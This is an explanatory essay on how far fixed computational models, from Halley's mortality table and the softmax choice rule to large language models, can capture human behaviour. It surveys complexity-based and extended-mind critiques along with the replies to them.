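# Limits of computational models of human behaviour for AI built from human data

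## What it means to capture human behaviour in a fixed model

A computational model of human behaviour is a procedure, usually a set of equations or a program, that takes a description of a situation and predicts what people will do in it. Psychologists use such models to study learning and choice, economists use them to forecast demand, and AI companies build very large ones from what people have written, chosen and done. People have long disputed how much of human thought and conduct such a procedure can capture, and the answer now affects what to expect from AI systems that learn from records of behaviour.

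Some of the earliest models needed no theory of people. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley studied the records of births and deaths that a pastor, Caspar Neumann, had kept in the city of Breslau. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how Halley used the records to make a table of how many inhabitants were alive at each age, then calculated the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year. Those odds could be used to price a life annuity, a yearly payment that continues for as long as the buyer lives. The English king had been selling annuities to everyone at fourteen times the yearly payout, which was too cheap for the young and too expensive for the old. Halley's table contains no information about why people die. It would price a thousand annuities well, but it would be of little use for predicting whether a particular buyer would live until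 next spring.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe computational models of behaviour as equations that link what an experimenter can observe (stimuli, outcomes, past experience) to what the person does next. The equations contain parameters, which are numbers the theory does not specify. Researchers fit the model, or "train" it in AI terms, by searching for the parameter values that make the recorded behaviour most probable. Behavioural data show what people did, said or chose, but usually not why. A model with enough parameters can fit chance patterns in one data set, so careful researchers hold out some of the data and test the model on them. A model is fixed if its parameters do not change after fitting.

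### The softmax rule

One small model turns up in nearly every field that studies choice. It gives the probability that a person picks option a as

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where U(a) is the value of option a to that person, the sum runs over all the options b on offer, and β is a parameter for how closely choices follow values. The usual name is the softmax rule. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) traces it to three independent origins: an axiom about choice that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, Daniel McFadden's derivation for economics in 1974, and the Boltzmann distribution of physics.

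If two options have values 2 and 1 and β is 1, the better option gets exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73%, of the choices. With β at 0 the split is even, and with β at 3 the better option gets 95%. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* points out that a low β can reflect random or exploratory choice, or merely a model that fails to capture what the participant is doing. Some of the apparent noise in a person's choices may therefore come from the model's errors, so β may not measure a trait of the person.

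As written, the rule cannot represent learning, because the values never change. The standard solution is to add a second equation that updates them. Wilson and Collins illustrate it with two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%, and a player who does not know which is which. After each play, the model moves the value of the chosen machine part of the way towards the result: new value = old value + α × (reward − old value). With a learning rate α of 0.1, a first win raises the value from 0 to 0.1 and a second raises it to 0.19. Over hundreds of plays, the simulated player gradually chooses the better machine more often, while α and β keep their fitted values. A model with fixed parameters can therefore describe a person who changes, provided the person changes in the way the equation allows.

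Accounting for tiredness requires a similar change to the model. The study of adolescents compared a constant β with one that rises or falls along a smooth curve over the trials, which requires an extra parameter for the curve's direction and speed. The study was not about fatigue, but a falling β would describe someone whose choices become sloppier towards the end of a session. It would not describe someone whose choices become sloppier and then improve after a coffee at trial 600.

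A fixed model of choice can predict badly when a new kind of option appears. In a classic example, a commuter is indifferent between a car and a blue bus and takes each half the time. The example goes back to Gérard Debreu in 1960, and *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) works it out in numbers. The bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Common sense suggests that the commuter will still take the car half the time and split the other half between the two buses. The softmax rule instead predicts one third for each option, because it holds the ratio between car and blue bus constant whatever other options are available. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

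Adjusting β does not help, and the property is hard to remove without giving up the rule. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves a version of a result that began with Luce's work. Suppose that there are at least three options, that the ratio of any two choice probabilities depends only on the difference between the two values, and that better options are always more likely to be chosen. The ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c equals the ratio of a to c, while the differences in value add. The only increasing function that turns sums into products is the exponential, so the choice rule must be softmax. Pitis offers this as advice on designing artificial agents, where the property may be desirable, but it is a liability in a description of people.

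One can measure how much error comes from giving each option a single fixed score. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard gives each chatbot one score, using the two-option form of the softmax rule. If one score were enough, two chatbots' results against shared opponents would predict how often each beats the other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes and found that this prediction fails for chatbots from the same family. For the larger and smaller versions of Llama 3, results against shared opponents imply that the larger should win 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive direct contests. Between dated versions of the same chatbot, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores imply, enough to turn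 a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The usual explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ.

A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error in the odds between related chatbots, but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The plain rule was therefore systematically wrong about people's choices but still good enough to rank chatbots. Its failure is not evidence against fixed models in general. Newer models such as *DeepHalo* (2026) use neural networks to let the set of options influence the choice, and their parameters are also fixed after training.

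### What stays fixed in a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of parameters, or weights. Its developer sets them in training and then freezes them for use. The output also depends on all the text the model is given. If the prompt adds that a person lost their job yesterday, the model's prediction of how they would answer a question about holiday plans will probably change, even though the weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.

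In a precise sense, a prompt acts like retraining. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that, for several common model designs, deleting the prompt and making a particular small change to the weights gives the same output. They tested this on Google's Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a Martian weather forecast given by a slightly annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the altered model produced the same words as the original model did with it. The equivalent change is different for each word generated and isn't stored.

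A model with fixed weights loses what it takes in during a session when the session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new ones. Providers work around this by retraining deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, rather than after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Other developers attach an external memory. In *Learning on the Job*, The Memory Company (2026) used a store of written rules distilled from earlier successes and corrections. Success rates rose as the store filled, although the model's weights did not change.

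Like the slot-machine player, a frozen language model applies a fixed rule to the history it receives, so its predictions change as that history changes. Its fixed parameters therefore fail to track a changing person only if the person changes in ways the rule cannot accommodate, or if the relevant part of their history never reaches the input.

### Two theses about computation

Disputes over these models often confuse a claim about what minds are with a claim about what computers can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the classical version of the theory, which holds that the mind is literally a computing system, similar in important respects to the abstract machines that Alan Turing defined in 1936. This theory is harder to state than it looks, and Richmond's *How Computation Explains* describes a well-known difficulty. If a thing computes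 whenever its successive states can be matched to the steps of a calculation, then a rock computes 5 + 7 = 12, because we can label its state in the first second "5", in the next "7" and in the third "12". Philosophers have proposed stricter definitions but have not settled on one.

The modelling thesis is only the weaker claim that a computer can represent and predict what minds do, just as it can predict rain without producing any. In one of Richmond's examples, engineers use the equations of fluids to model traffic jams without concluding that traffic is a fluid.

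Neither thesis implies the other. A good model of human choices could exist even if brains don't compute, and if brains do compute, we might still be unable to recover the program from records of behaviour. Felin and Holweg's *Theory Is All You Need* is mainly directed against the literal thesis, and rejects the picture of the mind as an input-output device. It argues that people reason from causal theories that can go beyond the evidence, as the pioneers of heavier-than-air flight did, while AI predicts from past data. Part of this argument also applies to the modelling thesis, because it implies that a model fitted to the past will mispredict people when they act on a new idea. We can test that by measuring prediction errors, without deciding whether the mind is a computer.

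### Five aims

Whether a model has captured behaviour depends on what the model is for. Suppose that on an average morning 73 of 100 commuters take the train and 27 take the bus. The softmax rule, with a value of 2 for the train, 1 for the bus and a β of 1, matches this average to the nearest percentage point. Halley's table also matched averages, and that is enough for a railway deciding how many carriages to run.

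Now suppose that 73 of the commuters always take the train and the other 27 always take the bus. The average is the same, but the model is wrong about every person. Predicting what one person will do requires data on that person. For example, *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* fits a preference and a β separately for each person making the choices.

A model can identify the right commuter every time and still not reproduce how that commuter decides. The rule describes someone who weighs two values, but many people simply repeat what they did yesterday, and Wilson and Collins give a model of pure repetition whose equations have almost the same form. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument against claims that language models think as people do. Language models match human performance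 on a text version of a standard test of abstract reasoning, but quite different internal processes can produce equal scores. They propose comparing rival models and disabling components to see which changes destroy the resemblance to human performance.

Acquiring human abilities is different from predicting human behaviour. A route planner that learns from the commuters' journeys may find better routes than any of theirs, yet be useless at predicting who will take which. Learning what people want is another separate task. The softmax model with a common pair of values treats the 27 bus passengers as people who prefer the train and keep making mistakes. They may instead like the bus or be unable to afford the train, and the record of journeys would look the same in each case.

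### Scores, ceilings and changed conditions

Studies of prediction often report R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average every time. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the average. Suppose each commuter in a group takes the train on a random 73% of mornings. A model that assigns everyone a 73% chance gives each person's probability correctly, but its R² is 0 because 73% is also the average. The remaining error is irreducible, meaning that no method can remove it without more information. A low R² alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is bad or the information is missing.

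A test-retest ceiling accounts for the fact that people sometimes answer the same question differently. Researchers put the same questions to the same people twice and use the rate of agreement as a benchmark. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a model gets 60% right, it has reached three quarters of the benchmark. The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because when people's inconsistency is mostly noise, a model can predict their answers better than their own earlier answers do. For example, a commuter who takes the train on a random 73% of mornings makes the same choice on two given mornings only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), but always predicting "train" is right 73% of the time.

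Both scores measure performance under the conditions of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which the data were gathered and those in which the model is used, such as a new bus line, a recession or a different country. Testing on held-out data doesn't show how well a model handles such a shift if those data come from the same source as the training data. Bakshi and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. Their correction for near-copies improved predictions on held-out votes, but when they applied it unchanged to newly released chatbots, the gains in head-to-head odds were too small to establish.

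### How AI systems use human data

The most familiar use is imitation. A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists the sources that may contain personal data: the public internet, licensed datasets, material from users and paid crowd workers, and chats that users allow the company to use. Felin and Holweg estimate that the leading models of early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word). A person would need more than 164,000 years to read that much text, while a child hears perhaps 36.5 million words in five years. A program can also imitate actions, for example by learning to steer from recordings that pair what drivers saw with how they turned the wheel. In both cases the developer usually wants the program to gain abilities, and its resemblance to particular people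 is a by-product.

Preference inference treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. To train a chatbot this way, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, so that applying the two-option softmax rule to the scores reproduces the votes. Finally, they train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Inverse reinforcement learning uses actions instead of votes and looks for a reward function, a scoring of outcomes, under which the observed actions make sense. Pitis describes the softmax rule as the default model of choice in this area, so the red bus problem applies here too. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) restates the problem for chatbots with three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If all three have equal reward, adding "feline" to the menu cuts the predicted share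 for "dog" from a half to a third, even though nobody's preferences have changed. It is not yet known whether reward models also have the error that Bakshi and colleagues measured. They call this a hypothesis because a reward model scores single answers to a given prompt, while the Arena scores a chatbot across all prompts.

Simulating people is the newest of these uses. A researcher gives a language model a description of a person, or that person's earlier answers, and asks it to respond to a survey or an experiment as the person would. A model conditioned on one individual's data is called a digital twin. The aim is to match averages or to predict individuals, and broad abilities do not make up for failing at either. Shah and colleagues say the research is still in its infancy and its findings conflict. They also report critics' warning that simulated respondents may reflect the demographic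 and cultural slant of the training text rather than the variety of a real population.

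## The argument from complex systems

The softmax model of a commuter leaves out factors such as a sore knee, a quarrel at breakfast or a rumour of a strike. A modeller can add these factors if they matter. Some philosophers and scientists argue that modellers of people would never finish adding factors, because people and societies are complex systems. Such systems have many interacting parts, and nobody can work out their joint behaviour by studying each part separately. The moderate version of the argument is that no single model can fully represent such a system, while the radical version is that no machine will ever have human-level intelligence.

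### Critical complexity

The moderate version, known as critical complexity, draws mainly on the philosophers Paul Cilliers and Alicia Juarrero. In *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely*, Cilliers argues that studying complex systems explains why our knowledge of them has to be limited, but he doesn't expect a grand science of complexity to solve the outstanding problems of the other sciences. Birhane and Sumpter (2022) used these ideas to criticise machine learning in *The games we play*.

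Complex systems are open, which means they have no natural boundary. A model of a commuter could cover only the commuter's body, or extend to the household or the transport network, and nothing about the commuter determines where it should stop. The modeller chooses a boundary to suit a purpose, and can't be sure that what falls outside it is irrelevant. Complex systems are also shaped by their histories. In Juarrero's words, "we carry our histories on our backs". The systems themselves change too, as football does when its rules change, or as Western societies did when attitudes to homosexuality shifted.

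The boldest claim is that complex systems are incompressible, meaning that no accurate representation of such a system is simpler than the system itself. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) illustrates the consequence with three models of a human being. A portrait helps us remember a friend, a shop mannequin helps us choose clothes, and a pig helps us study biology. Each is the best model for its purpose, but none reproduces a whole human being in simpler form.

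If "accurate" means leaving nothing out, the incompressibility claim is true but rather weak. A complete description of a brick would have to cover every molecule, yet builders predict well what bricks will do without one. The claim matters only where the omitted details change an outcome that someone cares about. In complex systems they sometimes do, because small causes can have large effects, but we can't infer from incompressibility alone how often or by how much.

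Birhane also argues from ambiguity. People understand things through what they can do with them, so a park bench means something different to a skateboarder, a homeless person and a casual visitor. People also keep changing as they interact with one another, and they never reach a finished state. Birhane holds that we can automate a process only if somebody has understood it completely, from a set beginning to a set end. Birhane therefore concludes that nobody can automate the understanding of people, and that people are unpredictable in principle, however much data and computing power we collect.

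The premise about automation seems too strong, because face recognition works even though nobody has written down a complete account of what makes a face recognisable. The conclusion is also narrower than it first sounds. Birhane grants that people have habits and follow conventions, and that we may be able to predict someone's general dynamics within a certain context and time. The argument rules out only precise prediction of a specific act, so a model could still match averages. It does limit the prediction of individuals, but it does not establish by how much.

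A more practical worry is Birhane's argument that the patterns models find in social data are often old norms and stereotypes. Amazon trained a hiring tool on ten years of job applications, most of them from men, and abandoned it in 2018 after discovering that it discriminated against women. A tool could match a company's past decisions perfectly without helping to identify who would do the job well.

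### Many partial models

Birhane and Sumpter illustrate their positive proposal mainly with football. Bookmakers and professional gamblers treat goals as independent events that occur at a rate set by the relative quality of the two teams. If a team's rate is 1.5 goals a match, the Poisson formula gives it a 22% chance of scoring none and a 33% chance of scoring exactly one. These models outperform the betting strategies of the bookmakers' customers.

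Models that treat football results as the outcome of a Poisson process are no use to the players, who already have some idea whether they are likely to win and want to know what to do about it. For them, analysts use records of past matches to estimate how likely each pass is to succeed and how much it is worth. Other researchers study the mechanics of a goalkeeper's dive. Others study football to learn about society, and have found that commentators praise non-white players for their "pace" and "power" but white players for their "hard work" and "mental skill". These models cannot be merged, and they can even conflict. For example, it would be odd to tell the players before kick-off that a Poisson process will determine the result.

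In what Birhane and Sumpter call Open Machine Learning, an expert picks a view of the system that answers some question, fits a model to it, and then combines several such views. In Closed Machine Learning, by contrast, a program learns from data with almost no human guidance, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess and Go. They argue that closed learning succeeds where the system's boundary is easy to draw, as in chess, where the position contains everything that matters to the game. Data about a crime always leaves out something relevant.

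Having several models of one system also weakens the common inference that a model explains a system if it predicts it well. A three-equation model, a simulation of every inhabitant of a city, and the odds in a betting market may all fit the data from one epidemic. If they do, we cannot tell from the fit which of them, if any, resembles the process behind the epidemic. Birhane and Sumpter welcome this variety of models and see no need to find a single correct one.

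The proposal rejects the belief that any one of the football models is the true picture. It still allows fixed models, since each of the football models can have fixed parameters. Large language models are an awkward case because a single network trained on match reports, coaching manuals and sociology can answer questions of all four kinds. Birhane and Sumpter classed such models as closed and cited incoherent answers from GPT-2, a 2019 model, as evidence that they reduce language to form without meaning, but that evidence is out of date. Cilliers preferred neural networks to rule-based models for complex systems. Van der Merwe objects in *On Paul Cilliers’ approach to complexity* that having a favourite type of model is inconsistent with holding that every model is provisional and none is exclusive.

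### The impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith made the radical case in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which they revised for a second edition in 2025. An early version of the argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), dealt only with conversation. It argued that no mathematical model can capture human dialogue, so no program can conduct it, and that a machine that cannot converse lacks general intelligence. The book extends the argument to all of human intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates it and answers two objections.

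The book identifies seven features of complex systems, which Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, sets out as follows:

- Change and evolution: parts come and go, and new types of part or interaction can appear.
- Element-dependent interactions: different parts play different roles, as proteins do in a cell, and the roles can change.
- Force overlay: several of the basic forces of physics act at once.
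- Non-ergodicity: averages over the system's possible states do not reveal the path that it will take.
- Drivenness: an outside source of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- Context-dependence: the border between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- Chaos: small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

Living things have all seven. The contrast is with "logic systems", such as simple machines, whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations.

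The argument relies heavily on two more terms. A synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or one of its components, or to emulate the system's behaviour. A model is adequate if what engineers build with it meets a stated set of requirements. An adequate model may be almost exact, or it may be an approximation whose errors don't matter for those requirements.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, and Simon each reconstruct the argument from the book. Put together, their versions run roughly like this:

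1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system.
3. To emulate that system, engineers need an adequate and synoptic model of it.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. Nobody can construct an adequate and synoptic model of such a system.
6. Therefore no machine will have human-level intelligence.

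Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They argue that we can never obtain the brain's equations and starting state, not that its activity would be uncomputable if we had them. They give the same answer to the objection that the brain is a physical system and a universal computer can simulate any physical system. The simulation would need the starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an open world.

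This is a fair reply to that objection, because it shows that a simulation possible in principle may be useless as a plan. But it assumes that the plan was to copy a brain particle by particle, which is not how anyone builds AI.

### Chaos, averages and changing rules

The logistic map is a standard example of chaos that involves no people, so it can show the effect of chaos by itself. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225, and it never settles into a cycle.

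Writing x as sin²θ shows how errors grow. Since 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), each step doubles the angle, and therefore doubles any error in the angle. After about 20 steps, an error has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so if we know the starting number to within one millionth, the error is now as large as the whole range and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

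The long-run statistics are still predictable. For almost every starting number, the repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly between 0° and 180°. The value x is below 0.25 when the sine of the angle is below one half, which happens from 0° to 30° and from 150° to 180°. Those ranges cover 60 of the 180 degrees, so x is below 0.25 one third of the time. A forecaster who can no longer predict the path could still set a fair price for insurance against low numbers, much as Halley could price annuities without knowing who would die next.

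The logistic map is ergodic, meaning that one run, followed for long enough, gives the same averages as a snapshot of many runs. Landgrebe and Smith base most of their argument on non-ergodic systems, and they borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. Using the population average to predict an individual's prospects would be badly wrong here, which is a sound warning about models of people.

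The gamble does not show that models fail, however. Two multipliers and a coin specify it completely, and a program that simulates it will get the spread of fortunes right. A program trained on the records of a million past players would also be well prepared for new ones, because the odds stay the same. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is much simpler than a real complex system. Yet they conclude from non-ergodicity that the data a model receives in use will always differ from its training data. The gamble is a counterexample to that inference as a general rule. The inference is more plausible for human history as a whole, since it has run only once and we can't sample alternatives.

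A model fails when the underlying rule changes. If we replace the 4 in the logistic map with 3.2, x soon alternates between 0.513 and 0.799, and the share of time it spends below 0.25 falls from one third to zero. No amount of data from the old regime would have let us predict the change. This is a clear example of distribution shift, the part of the argument that matters most for AI trained on past behaviour.

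The argument also applies to flexible models. A well-known theorem shows that a large enough simple neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as we like. But Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right parameters, does not cover inputs outside the domain, and applies only if there is a stable function to approximate.

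Still, a fixed procedure can handle some rule changes. Two successive values of x are enough to calculate the multiplier, so a program that receives recent values as input can detect the switch from 4 to 3.2 and adjust its forecast, much as a frozen language model adjusts to its prompt. The program can't adjust to a kind of rule it can't represent or to a change that hasn't happened yet. Whether a fixed procedure could handle most changes in human life is an empirical question that the seven features don't settle.

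### Practical and logical impossibility

Rapaport mainly attacks step 5, the claim that nobody can construct the required model. This could mean that no mathematics we now know is adequate, or that no possible mathematics could be. The book claims the latter. It draws a comparison with the halting problem, deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such an algorithm exists, and the book contains no proof of that type. Its evidence is a long survey of current methods and their failures, and its wording often covers only existing mathematics, as when it judges the nervous system beyond "any existing form of mathematics".

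The book considers future discoveries, but argues that the necessary advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport is not persuaded by this appeal to authority, and notes that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. Saba (2022), in a largely admiring review titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, similarly objects that "never" is a very long time.

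The 2026 restatement does little to settle the matter. Landgrebe and Smith describe the thesis as universal, holding for every machine that anyone will ever build, but they also write of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, which is much closer to what the evidence supports. They devote much of the essay to flawed tests of AI systems, but concede that these cannot establish impossibility. They also predict that machines given constantly renewed tests will fail on material absent from their training, which fits badly with AI systems' recent proofs of long-open mathematical conjectures.

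Another problem is that the book defines complex systems as those no one can model well enough to make predictions that technology can rely on. Rapaport notes that this makes step 5 true almost by definition. All the difficulty then moves to step 4, because showing that the brain is complex in this sense requires first showing that nobody can model it, which was the point in dispute.

Rapaport also objects that a partial model may be good enough. We act on partial knowledge, and a creature that tried to take everything into account would never act. He accuses Landgrebe and Smith of using "adequate" to mean "perfect", which is not quite fair because their definition allows approximations. The real disagreement is about what requirements a model must meet. For self-driving cars, for example, Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of a mathematical proof, while Rapaport would compare the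 number of serious accidents the cars cause with the number human drivers cause. By that standard, a model can make mistakes and still be adequate, and we can find out whether it is by counting its mistakes.

Saba adds that engineers can build things they have no model of. A program that rewrites itself as it runs may behave in ways no one can predict, yet it runs on an ordinary computer. If Saba is right, steps 2 and 3 are also doubtful, because a machine might become intelligent without its makers having a theory of intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, though an implicit one. That is true, but if implicit models count, our failure to write down the equations of the mind is no longer evidence that such a network can't exist.

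### Coping, types and tokens

Landgrebe and Smith have another argument for their conclusion, based on the world instead of the brain. They argue that we live among complex systems, such as weather, markets and other people, that nobody can model adequately. Because we cope with these systems anyway, they conclude that we must be doing something computers cannot do.

Simon replies with a dilemma about the word "cope". If it means doing as well as we would with adequate models of all these systems, then we don't cope. We pack both sun lotion and an umbrella when the weather is uncertain, most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. If "cope" means only muddling through like this, then we do cope, but there is no reason to think that it takes more than rules of thumb, which computers can follow. I think this is the most damaging objection, because it doesn't depend on optimism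 about future mathematics.

Simon objects to the argument from emulation by distinguishing types from tokens. A token is one particular thing, such as the hurricane now approaching Florida, and a type is a kind of thing, such as hurricanes in general. Meteorologists can generate an artificial hurricane that behaves like a typical one, even though they cannot calculate which houses the real one will hit. Similarly, there may be no model of Simon that would make every choice Simon makes, particularly when the options are finely balanced. But an engineer who wants human-level intelligence doesn't need such a model, because any system with abilities in the human range will do, even if it matches no existing person.

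It need not even be typical of humans. Simon draws an analogy with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing. Musicians still made music with it, and it would have been strange to insist that only a perfect copy of a drummer counts as music. This shows that steps 2 and 3 do not follow from what we know about complexity. It does not show that human-level AI is possible, and Simon does not claim that it does.

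The distinction matters more for mind uploading, the idea that a person could survive as a computer copy of their brain, because uploading is meant to preserve a particular person, the token. If nobody can model an individual brain closely enough, the copy will sooner or later choose differently from the original. Simon thinks this may be a reason to reconsider whether people could survive uploading, but that it doesn't refute the idea, since people already survive a good deal of change. A digital twin that answers surveys on someone's behalf faces a milder version of the same difficulty, because it has to match that person and not people in general.

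Simon also doubts that complexity separates brains from computers. The Game of Life runs on an ordinary, orderly computer, and a few fixed rules switch the cells of its grid on and off according to their neighbours. Yet in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. The book argues that whatever runs on a logic system can only model a logic system, but Simon thinks this confuses the machine doing the calculation with what the calculation represents. Artificial neural networks are also hard to predict without knowing their exact parameters, because a slightly stronger link between two artificial neurons could change one decision and, through it, many later ones. It is still an open question whether brains are chaotic when they work well or only close to it.

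### The atmosphere and society

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that machines can only partially emulate the human mind and body, just as a weather forecast only partially emulates the weather. Their comparison supports models more than they intended, because forecasts save lives even though the atmosphere is chaotic, driven by the sun and impossible to measure completely.

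In 2022, Birhane and Sumpter reported that programs that learned from data alone were better at predicting the weather over the next few hours, while models that combined learning with atmospheric physics were better over days or weeks. Learned models have since come into use for longer forecasts too. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths very well in that year's season.

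Storm forecasts predict tokens, meaning individual named storms, so chaos doesn't make token-level prediction impossible. It limits how far ahead we can predict, and better models can extend that limit. Nobody can yet predict a landfall to the street several days ahead, but an evacuation order doesn't require that precision. Similarly, a model might predict what a person will do this week but fail completely for next year.

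The analogy has limits, because the atmosphere is in some ways easier to model than human behaviour. The physics of air does not change, so old storms remain good evidence about new ones. A barometer measures the same quantity everywhere, but what counts as a crime depends on the law and on who enforces it, so a model of "criminality" fixes a definition that societies keep revising. Birhane and Sumpter warn that even for the atmosphere, a program that has learned only from past data would probably be dangerously inaccurate about long-term climate change, where conditions move outside the range of the record. Societies may move outside the range of their own records much more often.

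Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that the complexity of societies differs in kind, not just in degree, from that of natural systems such as the weather. Nations, markets and religions consist partly of shared beliefs, and cease to exist when people stop holding those beliefs. People can also learn about a regularity in their own behaviour and then break it, whereas a forecast does not change a storm. They therefore conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense.

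That conclusion is plausible for universal laws, but it doesn't rule out weaker regularities. Some of these still hold after they are published. Halley's table of mortality in Breslau, for example, did not help anyone who studied it live longer. Törnberg and Uitermark accept that models of epidemics help to explain how behaviour spreads, and that Thomas Schelling's model of segregation reveals a real mechanism. In Schelling's model, even a slight preference for neighbours of one's own group produces sharply divided neighbourhoods. But the model takes the two groups and their preferences as given, and in a real city these are much of what needs explaining.

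Simulations built from language models might do better here, since their simulated people can discuss a norm, dispute it and persuade one another to drop it. Törnberg and Uitermark see an opportunity in this, but also a drawback. In Schelling's model, a researcher knows why a household moved because the researcher wrote the rule. When a language model makes the decision, the reason is spread over billions of parameters, and it is much harder to show that the simulated society works as the real one does.

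## The argument that thinking extends beyond the individual

On the critical complexity view, the modeller decides where a commuter ends and the surroundings begin. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists go further and hold that people do part of their thinking in notebooks, on screens and in conversation. If they are right, a model of the individual alone leaves out some of that person's thinking. This would be a problem for anyone who relies on behavioural data, which usually records what a person did but rarely what they had to hand at the time.

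*4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) sorts such views into four kinds. Thinking is embodied if the body's ability to sense and move shapes it, embedded if it depends on its social and material surroundings, enactive if it arises through active engagement with the world, and extended if tools can become part of it. Many people hold all four views, but the extended and enactive views have quite different consequences for modelling.

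### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players steer falling shapes into slots. A player can check whether a shape will fit by imagining it turned, which takes about a second. Pressing a button to turn the shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, not only to put it in place. If a player had a brain implant that turned the shape just as fast, we would happily count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers could see no relevant difference between the implant and the button except where they are.

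They generalised this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. It holds that a part of the world is part of a person's thinking when it works as a process we would, without hesitation, count as thinking if it happened in the person's head.

Their best-known example extends the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They reject the alternative that Otto believes only that the notebook contains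 the address, because we would then have to mention the notebook in explaining almost everything he does. They consider that as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory.

In a variant of the example that matters more for modelling, Twin Otto is identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he goes there. A perfect model of Otto's brain would make the same prediction for both men unless it also had the contents of each man's notebook.

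Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can get the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and it is there because he accepted it in the past. They regard the fourth as debatable. It does not matter that Otto showers without the notebook, since Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps. If the notebook were often missing when he needed it, his case might be weaker, because the entries could no longer guide what he does. They thought that the internet would usually lack several of these features, but that some computer files might have them, and so might one partner's memory in an unusually interdependent couple.

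The paper lists its two authors "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", so they were not equally convinced. Gertler, a philosopher and critic of the thesis, finds its claim about beliefs more contentious than its claim about processing. Someone can accept that a calculator does some of a person's arithmetic and still deny that anyone's beliefs are in a notebook.

### Being coupled and being a part

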